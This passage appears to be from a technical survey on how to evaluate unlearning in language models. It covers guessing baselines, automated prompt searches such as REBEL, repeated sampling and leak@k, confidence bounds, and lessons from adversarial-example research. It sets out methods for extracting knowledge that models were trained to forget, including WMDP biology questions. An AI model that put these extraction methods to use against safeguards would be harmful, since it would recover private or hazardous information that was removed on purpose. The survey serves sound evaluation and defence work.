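The definition has a weakness that does not depend on the age of the model. If a question has $N$ equally likely answers, a guesser who knows nothing about the fact and makes $B$ different guesses succeeds with probability

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{B}{N}\right).$$

With 20 possible answers and 20 guesses, the guesser always succeeds. There are only seven continents, so a model that can list them could never count as having forgotten which one a mountain is on. When some answers are more likely than others, the guesser's success rate with $B$ guesses is the sum of the $B$ highest probabilities, which can be close to 1 even when hundreds of answers are possible.

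The example Patil and colleagues use to illustrate their attacks has this problem. The deleted fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. A model trained on no text about the university would still rank Spain near the top of its candidate answers, because Madrid is in the name. Even a perfect deletion of the fact would therefore fail under the definition.

Patil and colleagues did not control for guessing by running the attacks on a model that had never held the facts. They kept only facts that GPT-J answered correctly before the edit, which ensures that there was something to delete but also lets in every answer that GPT-J could guess from the question. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 38 per cent comes from leftover knowledge and how much from guessing. The low figures for the last defence do not settle this either, because making all words equally likely in the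 middle layers would suppress correct guesses there as well as memories.

Retraining GPT-J without each fact would have been impractical, but both datasets pair each question with a plausible wrong answer, which could serve as a rough control. One could count how often that wrong answer appears among the 20 candidates. If it appeared in 5 per cent of lists and the right answer in 38 per cent, listing words of the right kind would not explain most of the attack's successes. This control would still underestimate how often the attack succeeds by guessing on questions like the one about Madrid, where the question itself makes the right answer more likely.

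The full success rate measures the risk to the account, because the thief doesn't care why a guess was right. A data owner who wants to know whether the developer removed their data needs only the excess over the baseline, which is the success rate against a retrained model.

### How the budget moves the verdict

The attacker's success rate can only rise as the list of candidates grows. On GPT-J, the better of the two internal attacks recovered 18 per cent of answers with one candidate and 38 per cent with 20, so about half of the facts that count as undeleted with 20 candidates would count as deleted with one. An attacker allowed one guess for every token in the model's vocabulary, about 50,000, would recover every one-token answer from any model.

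No single value of $B$ suits all facts. Patil and colleagues remark that a phone number on a list of ten is hardly private. They are right, because narrowing ten million equally likely numbers down to ten supplies $\log_2(10^7/10)$, or about 20 bits of information. But a list of 20 languages supplies no information if only those 20 were possible to begin with. It would make more sense to set the budget for each kind of fact by the number of plausible answers, or to keep one budget and subtract the guesser's score.

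Success levelled off after about 20 candidates in all three attacks, but a plateau shows only the limit of one method of generating candidates. The model may still hold facts that another method can recover. Against the last defence in the table, both internal attacks recovered less than 3 per cent of the facts with a budget of 20, while rewording recovered 28 per cent.

The method of making the list also has to be one the attacker could use. Patil and colleagues produced their rewordings by paraphrasing the whole sentence, including the right answer, and then cutting the answer off the end. This requires having the answer already, which a data owner would but a thief might not. A thief without the answer could reword the question in other ways, though perhaps with less success.

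### A second model looks for the prompt

Newer studies use a second language model to reword the questions and learn from failed attempts. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), one model proposes variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and the score for each answer determines which variants the first model develops further. The search stops at the first success or after 4,220 prompts per question, about 200 times the budget of Patil and colleagues.

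On TOFU, a third model judges each answer by comparing it with the correct one. To count as correct, a name must be complete, and a longer answer must be the exact phrase or a very close paraphrase. On WMDP, whose questions have four options, the search succeeds if the unlearned model gives the correct option the highest probability.

Rybak and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on the 400 questions of TOFU's largest forget set and six methods on 100 biology questions from WMDP. The table shows the percentage of answers recovered for the five methods they tested on both. SimNPO is a simplified version of negative preference optimization.

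| Method | TOFU, original question | TOFU, after search | WMDP, original question | WMDP, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 8.3 | 21 | 31 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.0 | 22.0 | 28 | 69 |
| "I don't know", ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5 | 22.0 | 32 | 93 |
| Negative preference optimization | 4.8 | 36.3 | 25 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 60.0 | 22 | 33 |

For every method, the search also recovered more than drawing 1,000 random answers to the original question did. The ordinary scores do not predict how much the search recovers. Negative preference optimization and SimNPO look similar on both benchmarks before the search, but after it SimNPO leaks far more than negative preference optimization on TOFU and far less on WMDP.

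The table's TOFU results are more reliable than its WMDP results. Guessing a full answer is usually hard on TOFU, but on WMDP a model that knows nothing picks the right option a quarter of the time, and the search needs only one wording that works. If each wording produced an independent random choice, ten wordings would succeed on 94 per cent of questions. Gradient difference and SimNPO stayed near 32 per cent after thousands of wordings, so the choices are not independent. But these low scores may reflect a habit of choosing the same letter rather than a lack of knowledge, since rewording a question rarely changes the answer of a model with that habit. In two examples that Rybak and colleagues print, the SimNPO model gave option B probabilities of 0.85 and 0.82 on unrelated questions.

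A search can also put the answer into the prompt. In REBEL, the model that searches for prompts is given the right answer and told not to reveal it. In one published example, the answer concerns a writer's childhood in Karachi, and the successful prompt names Karachi. The unlearned model had already named the city in reply to the original question, but the judge didn't count it. The selection of a prompt can also leak information less visibly. Choosing one prompt out of 4,220 can convey up to 12 bits, and the answer to a four-option question needs only 2.

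Feng and colleagues tested how much an optimised prompt can raise a model's accuracy. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy and seven of the questions to find a string of text to put before each question. With the string added, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that the string carried knowledge into the model, though it may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had. Either way, the original model had not undergone unlearning, so such a gain cannot by itself show that unlearning failed. Feng and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on the information an attacker can put into the model, just as Patil and colleagues limit the number of guesses an attacker can take from it.

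### Recovery rates close to those of the original model

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) adapted REBEL's search to a larger Llama model and TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. It tested four unlearning methods with eight styles of prompt, from plain questions to role-play. All four methods had easily passed the ordinary test, with forget quality between 0.765 and 0.999. Yet the attacks recovered on average 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of the answers, compared with 87.5 per cent for the model before unlearning.

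Taken at face value, this means that unlearning did almost nothing. Clever framing cannot explain the result, because the plain questions alone had success rates of 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. When Rybak and colleagues tested the same four methods, the original questions recovered at most 4.8 per cent. The two studies used different models and forget sets, and Gupta and colleagues also reworded and retried failed prompts, but the threshold for counting a leak probably explains much of the difference. Gupta and colleagues count a leak whenever the judge's score exceeds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the judge in REBEL classified answers scoring around 0.8 as not leaked.

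One annotator checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the three errors were wrong answers that scored above the low threshold. One described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they are a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored it 0.739. The other called a novelist an expert on computer programming and scored just above the threshold. The third error was a correct disclosure that fell below the threshold, with a score of 0.190. The ten answers were not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

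Even correct answers may not be leaks. The counted disclosures include that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male and that he was born in Kuwait City, and a model that had never seen TOFU could well give both answers. But one of the unlearned models also said, in the exact words of the training data, that he had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. A model that had never seen TOFU would be very unlikely to do that. Some of the material meant to be forgotten therefore remains, but the percentages do not show how much.

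The missing control would have taken little extra work, because measuring forget quality already requires a retrained model. Running the same attacks on that model would have shown how many of the 40 answers can be guessed and how often the judge accepts invented ones. A score of 70 per cent for the retrained model would make the unlearned models look nearly perfect, while a score of 10 per cent would mean their forget quality was badly misleading.

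The headline figures are also averages over eight styles of prompt, each of which is an attack. The most effective style recovered between 85 and 95 per cent of the facts, depending on the method, and an attacker who tried all eight on every fact would do at least as well. The averages therefore understate the worst case, although guesses and false leaks may inflate them.

### What a search can establish

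A search tries a tiny part of what an attacker could type. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, there are about $10^{102}$ different prompts of 20 tokens, and REBEL tries at most 4,220 per question. Every genuine success proves that the worst case is at least that bad. A failure shows only that this search found nothing. For any attack $A'$ in the permitted class $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \text{AttackSuccess}_A@B \ \geq\ \text{AttackSuccess}_{A'}@B,$$

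and no number of failed attacks turns this lower bound into an upper one. Researchers who study image classifiers have had long experience of defences that survived every published attack until someone designed a better one.

Trials by Rybak and colleagues show that the bound can change with the search settings. They ran three versions of the search against SimNPO on 200 TOFU questions, varying how many prompts it tried at each stage and how long it continued. The versions recovered 42.0, 47.5 and 51.0 per cent of the answers. For the main experiments, they chose a compromise between two of these versions to save computing time, so their published rates depend partly on how much computing time they were willing to use.

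The lower bound holds only for what the search measures, which is whether some prompt makes the model produce the answer. A success proves this if the judge is right, but the answer may not have come from the forget set, because the model may have guessed it or the prompt may have supplied it. Attacking a retrained model with the same budget would account for both possibilities, provided that the search starts afresh on that model. Reusing the prompts that worked on the unlearned model would be unfair, because the search selected them for their effect on the unlearned model.

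An upper bound would have to come from a stronger kind of attacker. Feng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks that retrain the model tend to recover at least as much as attacks that only prompt it, so if a retraining attack fails, prompts will probably fail too. But this is only a pattern in experiments, and retraining can teach a model new facts even more easily than a prompt can.

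## Asking the same question many times: the leak@k measure

An attacker can also repeat the same question. Most products sample their answers, so a model may give a false answer a hundred times and the forgotten one on the next try. An evaluator who uses greedy decoding gets only one answer per question and cannot observe this. Benchmark designers have begun to test for it. For example, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes plain sampling among its methods for recovering forgotten knowledge.

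### How decoding settings hide or reveal an answer

Two settings control how random the sampling is. Temperature, written $T$, changes how strongly the software favours probable tokens. It replaces the probability $p_i$ of each token by

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding. The other setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens by sampling only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen value. A top-p of 1 keeps all tokens.

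Suppose an unlearned model has to name the subject of a writer's books. It gives "psychology" a probability of 0.6 and "leadership", the answer it was meant to forget, 0.4. Greedy decoding produces "psychology" every time. With temperature and top-p both at 1, "leadership" appears in 40 per cent of answers, and lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces this to 12 per cent. With a top-p of 0.5, "leadership" never appears, because "psychology" alone makes up more than half of the probability.

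Reisizadeh and colleagues report a real case much like this one from TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. One unlearned model answered "psychology" when asked once, but the most revealing of its 128 answers named leadership. They also found that top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. Leakage hardly grew with the number of answers at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but it clearly grew at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1. This is probably because a top-p of 0.2 leaves only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, which makes decoding nearly greedy.

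A developer who hosts a model chooses both decoding settings and can therefore reduce leakage without any unlearning. Anyone who has the weights can choose other settings, so a leak rate describes the model only under the settings used to measure it.

In a longer answer, a single token can determine whether the model produces the rest. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model that had memorised a passage. Given the first 50 tokens, the model ranked the correct token first for each of the next 36. It ranked the correct token after that second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the passage, although the model would have ranked every later token first if the correct one had been chosen. With sampling, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing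 the whole continuation, or about one in six. An unlearning method could therefore pass a greedy test by moving one token from first place to second.

Reisizadeh and colleagues saw something similar in an unlearned model that should have forgotten the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 0.18. After "£45.5", it gave the final 0 a probability of 0.86. These are averages over just two samples, but they illustrate how a model can still assign a high probability to the end of an answer when it is unlikely to begin that answer.

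### One patient attacker and many ordinary users

Let $r$ be the leak rate, the probability that one sampled answer to a given question reveals the fact. The probability of at least one leak in $n$ independent answers is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

At a leak rate of 1 per cent, 128 answers include at least one leak with a probability of about 72 per cent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generalize the formula above to all the users of a deployed model. If $n$ users each ask one question, with leak rates $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the probability of at least one leak, which they call the aggregate risk, is $1-\prod_i(1-r_i)$. When the rates are equal, this reduces to the formula above, so a fact is as likely to leak when 128 users ask once each as when one user asks 128 times.

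The consequences can still differ. A limit on queries per account stops the one person but not the customers. The one person can also compare all 128 answers and, as Hayes and colleagues point out, can often check them by other means. A customer who receives the right address, while many others receive invented ones, has no particular reason to believe it.

Repeated sampling falls between the average-case and worst-case standards because the questions are ordinary, but only the most revealing of the k answers to each one counts. With one answer per question, the measure is a plain average, and increasing k moves it towards the worst case.

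Averaging over answers can hide the effects of sampling. For negative preference optimization (NPO) on TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that greedy answers leaked on 19.0 per cent of questions and sampled answers leaked 20.5 per cent of the time. Sampling added leaks on questions where the greedy answer was safe, with 10.7 per cent of sampled answers leaking, and removed some where the greedy answer leaked, with only 62.4 per cent of sampled answers leaking. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, but someone who asks repeatedly benefits from the added leaks and loses little from the removed ones.

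### An upper limit on the leak rate

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) treats leakage as a random variable. The model's answer $Y$ to a fixed question is random, so its leakage $X = h(Y)$, a number between 0 and 1, is random too. An evaluator samples $n$ answers, measures the leakage of each, and uses the results to put an upper limit on what the model is likely to leak in future.

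In the simplest case, an answer either leaks the fact or does not, and the only unknown is the leak rate $r$. Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard result from 1934. If $s$ of the $n$ answers leaked, the bound is the value of $r$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{s}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i}=\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of error that the evaluator accepts. At any higher leak rate, so few leaks would be less probable than $\alpha$. If no answer leaked, the equation reduces to $(1-r)^n=\alpha$, and the bound is $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. For 200 answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 1.5 per cent.

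After 200 answers without a leak, we can be 95 per cent confident that the leak rate is below about 1.5 per cent. This is weak assurance against a patient attacker. If the rate were 1.5 per cent, the attacker would have an 85 per cent chance of getting a leak in 128 tries. A model with a leak rate of 1 per cent would give 200 answers without a leak about 13 per cent of the time.

Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 answers without a leak. The confidence level also applies to only one question at a time. To be 95 per cent confident about all 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set at once, an evaluator can divide the permitted risk of error equally among them. With 200 leak-free answers to each question, the bound then rises to about 4.4 per cent per question.

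For scores between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues use a different bound on the probability that an answer leaks more than a given threshold. It adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ to the share of sampled answers above the threshold. With 200 answers, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so the yes-or-no version is far more precise when leaks are rare.

They applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten everything, but when they sampled answers, the bound exceeded 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. The bound is an upper limit on the leak rate, not an estimate of it, and any answer containing the right keyword counted as a leak, even a lucky guess. In a separate experiment, they sampled 1,024 answers to one TOFU question from several unlearned models. Models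 with identical greedy scores had very different distributions of leakage.

Scholten and colleagues trained models to be more certain of their answers to forget-set questions, so that sampling would rarely produce anything unusual. This greatly reduced the spread of the scores in their tests. Reisizadeh and colleagues later added the same training to NPO and found slightly more leakage than with NPO alone, however many answers they sampled. They used a different model and scoring method, so the training's effect may depend on either.

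Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover only the questions tested. Jones and colleagues address the variation between questions by estimating the probability of a bad answer for each question in a small sample, fitting a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extending it to a much larger set of questions. In tests on misuse, mostly requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the sample, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound needs no assumption about the model.

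### The expected worst of k answers

In November 2025, Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed a measure that depends directly on the number of tries. For one question, let $S_1, \dots, S_k$ be the leakage scores of $k$ independently sampled answers. Then

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right],$$

the expected score of the most revealing answer. If each score is either 0 or 1, this equals $1-(1-r)^k$. The reported figure is the average over all questions.

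To estimate it, they sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and average the highest score over every possible group of $k$ answers. If $c$ of the answers leak and the scores are 0 or 1, this gives

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak. Suppose 2 of 10 answers leak and $k$ is 3. Of the 120 groups of three, 56 contain no leak, so the estimate is $1-56/120$, or about 0.53. The procedure is the same with graded scores. If three answers score 0, 0.5 and 1, the highest scores in the three pairs are 0.5, 1 and 1, so the estimate of leak@2 is their average, about 0.83.

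The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. Drawing just $k$ answers and recording the highest score is also unbiased, but less stable, because with yes-or-no scoring each question gives either 0 or 1.

Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set, using models based on a small version of Llama 3.2. A separate language model scored each answer 1 if it implied the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results with temperature and top-p both at 1.

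| Model or method | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

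BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as two levels of one optimisation problem. It is unrelated to the benchmark called BLUR. PMC repeatedly trains a model on a selection of its own answers. RULE-GradDiff, the new method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, builds on gradient difference.

The number of answers can change which method looks better. With one answer per question, LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO, but with 128 it leaks more. A developer would choose LoUK if they expect people to ask once, but might choose BLUR-NPO if they expect attackers to ask many times.

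The scores also rise more slowly than they would if all questions were equally likely to leak. If every question had the retrained model's average leak rate of 16.9 per cent, about 95 per cent of questions would leak at least once in 16 answers. The measured figure is 44.7 per cent, so some questions must leak often while others hardly leak at all. The average over questions does not show this variation.

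The averages are stable. In 25 repetitions with new random samples, apparently on the gradient-difference model, their standard deviation was at most 0.007. Estimates for individual questions are much less certain. If none of the 200 answers to a question leaks, its estimated leak@128 is 0, but the Clopper-Pearson calculation showed that the true value could be as high as 0.85.

### Why a model that never saw the facts "leaks"

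The retrained model had no training data about the forgotten authors, yet for 62 per cent of the questions about them, at least one of its 128 answers counts as a leak. Its greedy answers count as leaks on 8.3 per cent of questions. These leaks cannot come from memory, so part of every score in the table must come from something else.

Guessing is an obvious explanation, as it was for the lists of candidate answers. Even if each answer is an independent guess with a one in 1,000 chance of being right, 128 answers include a right one 12 per cent of the time. Some questions also make guessing easier. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark based on news articles and books, has a question about which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. A retrained model gave the right number, 669, within 64 answers. A model that tries numbers close to 666 would soon find it.

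Scoring may also contribute to the figure. Each TOFU answer scored either 0 or 1, with no partial credit, but the judge could still give a partial answer a 1. In one published example, the reference answer says that an author writes about leadership, with a focus on personal growth, professional development and organisational effectiveness. An answer that left out organisational effectiveness scored 1. For the news questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues used ROUGE, which does give partial credit.

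Taking the highest of many scores also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepted 1 per cent of false answers, independently each time, 72 per cent of questions would appear to leak within 128 answers. Real mistakes are probably not independent, since a judge that rejects one wrong answer will tend to reject similar ones. Reisizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which makes it less likely that one judge's errors fully explain the results. Still, a judge accurate enough for greedy answers may make too many mistakes for leak@128.

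The third explanation is that the forgotten authors resemble the others. GPT-4 wrote all 200 profiles, and the retrained model learned from 180 of them. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) warns that this common origin may leak information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, tested a larger retrained model on the same forget set. They told their judge, GPT-4o, to exclude anything one could plausibly guess from the question. GPT-4o still classified 23.75 per cent of the retrained model's answers as leaks, compared with 98.25 per cent of the original model's.

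Their examples suggest that the judge did not always follow this instruction. When asked how the city of Baku inspired an author, the retrained model mentioned its rich history and diverse culture, much as the reference answer does. When asked whether another author's books had been adapted for film, it correctly said no. One could guess both answers without special knowledge. In a third example, it said an author who mainly writes in a genre called "Love Inspired" had also tried historical fiction, which is harder to guess from the question alone. Kim and colleagues attribute such answers to patterns shared by the authors in the retain and forget sets.

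The baseline is much lower when the target is a long exact text. Hayes and colleagues estimated how often Pythia 2.8B would reproduce 50 tokens of an email word for word. With 500,000 tries, the model had at least a 90 per cent chance of success for 4.4 per cent of the emails in its training data, and for 0.3 per cent of emails it had never seen. The unseen emails came from a different collection, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that repeated sampling rarely produces a long text by chance. The retrained model scores high on TOFU because the facts are short and guessable.

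For data-level unlearning, what matters is how far a model's leak@k score exceeds the retrained model's. With one answer per question, the original model's excess is 0.119, and NPO removes 69 per cent of it. With 128 answers, the excess is 0.264, and NPO removes 53 per cent. The excess peaks at 0.283 with 32 answers, then shrinks because even the retrained model guesses many answers correctly when given enough tries. Sampling more answers makes the test harder to pass, but beyond a certain point it also makes the test worse at distinguishing memory from guessing.

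Another solution is to use targets for which the chance of a correct guess is known. In one experiment, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses random noise as the material to forget. The test statistic follows a standard normal distribution for a model that has never seen the noise, and shifts upwards for a model that has trained on it. Researchers can therefore check for forgetting without a retrained model. However, random noise cannot be paraphrased, so success with noise may not carry over to facts about a person.

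### Scoring below the retrained model

BLUR-NPO, LoUK, PMC and RULE-GradDiff all score below the retrained model, which never saw the data, at every value of $k$ in the table. These scores are averages, so a model with a lower score can still reveal a fact that the retrained model does not. In the example about the author of leadership books, at least one of BLUR-NPO's 128 answers named leadership, whereas the most revealing of the retrained model's 128 answers gave "psychology".

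RULE-GradDiff's score of 0.041 is low enough to need explaining. In each of three rounds, RULE samples 20 answers to each forget-set question, picks out those that the judge accepts as correct, and trains the model against them. On TOFU, both the questions and the judge are the same as in the final test, so the result shows that training can remove right answers to these questions but is little evidence that it removes them for reworded ones.

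On the news questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained RULE on questions that did not overlap with the test, and the improvement was much smaller. With 128 answers per question, RULE scored 0.68, against 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. With one answer, RULE did slightly worse, at 0.15 against 0.12. The base method and the score also differed from those used on TOFU, so this comparison alone does not prove that the TOFU result depends on training on the test questions.

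A very low score can even reveal the forgotten fact. A model with no information would probably give each answer some of the time when asked one of TOFU's yes-or-no questions repeatedly. If the model has been trained to always give the wrong answer, anyone who knows about the training can reverse the answer. This works less well for questions with many possible answers, such as an author's genre, but a plausible genre that never comes up is still a clue. A model that refuses or changes the subject avoids this problem.

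Refusals and strange answers can also reveal what a model was made to forget. With the method in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which is for language models that do not write from left to right, one model gave empty replies to 72 per cent of forget-set questions and another to 99 per cent. At most 0.5 per cent of replies to other questions were empty, so anyone who asked about a list of authors could see which ones the developer had removed. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls this kind of accidental disclosure the "Streisand effect".

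Kim and colleagues measured how strange the answers were by the probability the retrained model gave them. Six of the methods they tested leaked less than the retrained model, but their answers received a typical probability per token of between 0.0001 and 0.14, compared with 0.86 for the retrained model's own answers. This comparison overstates the difference, because a model tends to give its own answers high probability, and even the original model's mostly correct answers received only 0.12. Cho and colleagues used a better control, several retrained models with different random seeds. These models gave similar probabilities to one another's answers, while the unlearned models gave those answers much lower probabilities.

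The marks can also be statistical. *MUSE* tests whether an observer can tell from a model's probabilities that a text was in its training data. Some methods push the probabilities of forgotten text so low that the text stands out. *GROM* (2026) reports scores above 100 for NPO and gradient difference on the news part of the benchmark. The retrained model scores 0, and positive scores indicate too much suppression. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that this score can vary considerably with the choice of texts, but random variation is unlikely to explain values so far from 0.

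Kim and colleagues regard the retrained model as the wrong target. They aim to minimise leakage in the answers, which they consider more practical than imitating a model that sometimes guesses correctly. This is reasonable for knowledge-level unlearning, because a correct guess can do as much harm as a remembered answer, and a visible refusal does no harm if everyone already knows that the topic is off limits.

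A model's failure to answer questions about a private person may itself disclose something about them. If the model answers questions about everyone else in an article but not about that person, an observer can infer that someone probably asked for the name to be removed. A score far below the retrained model's is therefore a failure of data-level unlearning, as is a score far above it, because an observer can use either to tell the unlearned model from the retrained one.

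## The analogy with adversarial examples

Searching for a revealing prompt and sampling the same question many times are both ways to find a model's worst behaviour. Researchers studied the same problem in image classifiers years earlier, and work on worst-case unlearning uses many of their ideas. An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier err. In the best-known kind, the attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and makes it mislabel the picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

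### Ordinary risk and robust risk

The usual way to measure a classifier is by its average loss. Let $x$ be a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ the loss, which is high when the classifier does badly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set this ordinary risk beside a robust risk, in which an attacker may change each picture first:

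$$R_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{robust}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

$\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its size. Changes up to size $\epsilon$ form a "ball" around the original picture. Under one common measure of size, $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change, and a typical limit is 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the full range of brightness. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, ordinary risk is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and robust risk is the share that an attacker can make it get wrong.

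Robust risk takes the worst case over changes to each picture, then averages over pictures. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe it as "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". If the robust risk is 11 per cent, an attacker given a random picture usually fails, but one who can choose the picture always succeeds. Measures of unlearning that score the worst paraphrase of each question, or the best of 20 guesses, likewise take the worst case for each fact, then average over facts.

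To train a robust classifier, Mądry and colleagues minimised the robust risk by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to attack the current classifier. Their method computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the picture back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the classifier does well on the attacked pictures. In 2017, the resulting networks correctly labelled more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits and 46 per cent of small colour photographs under the strongest attacks the researchers tried.

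If the true maximum loss is small, no permitted change can fool the network, but the method finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the final losses for each picture were close together. They took this as evidence that other attacks based on the same information would do little better, but acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss might exist.

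### Defences that failed against new attacks

Many other defences did much worse than their inventors had reported. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that later attacks showed to be weaker than claimed. A common reason for the overestimates was that the inventors had tested against existing attacks designed for other defences. Some defences, for example, make the loss change erratically or hardly at all near each picture. An attack that follows the slope of the loss then fails to find the pictures that fool the classifier, although they still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can get around it by building a similar classifier without the defence, attacking that one and reusing the pictures that worked.

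In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into rules for testing defences. Evaluators should state a threat model, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. Most importantly, they should test with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks of very little use.

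Random testing cannot replace this search. A system that fails once in a billion trials has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of passing a million random trials. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Anyone who claims that a defence is secure therefore bears the burden of proof, and should try as hard as they can to break it themselves.

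Some of the rules check whether the attack itself works. Allowing larger changes to a picture should never make an attack less successful, and allowing unlimited changes should make it succeed every time. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure with small changes is not evidence of robustness. Evaluators should also pick the best attack for each picture before averaging over pictures. Using only the attack with the best average understates what an attacker with several methods can do. The same is true in unlearning when different styles of question draw out different facts.

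These rules apply to unlearning almost unchanged, because they concern how to search for a maximum, which doesn't depend on the inputs being images. If a model has been trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly, a standard attack that looks for prompts producing the right answer may find nothing, but an adaptive attacker would reverse the model's answers. Likewise, the defence that Patil and colleagues found to be weak against reworded questions would have passed a test that used only attacks on internal states.

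Published evaluations often fall short of this standard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, reports that most evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts. It concludes that the main benchmarks measure suppression well but cannot certify removal against someone who tries to recover the knowledge.

The rules matter more for language models whose weights are published. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method before the defender responds. A company that hosts its own model can observe attacks and change the model, but it cannot change copies of weights it has published, and attackers can study those for as long as they like.

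### Doubts about the small-change attacker

The ball in the definition of robust risk is convenient, but Gilmer and colleagues doubt that it describes many real attackers. In one popular example, a criminal makes invisible changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash, but knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag would be far easier. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture to do so because viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they don't have to stay close to an original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no convincing case.

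They also showed that a defence built for the ball gives little protection outside it. They took the network for handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained, then the best defence on that test, and reduced its accuracy to zero by changing only background pixels, which left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network, produced an error after a median of six attempts.

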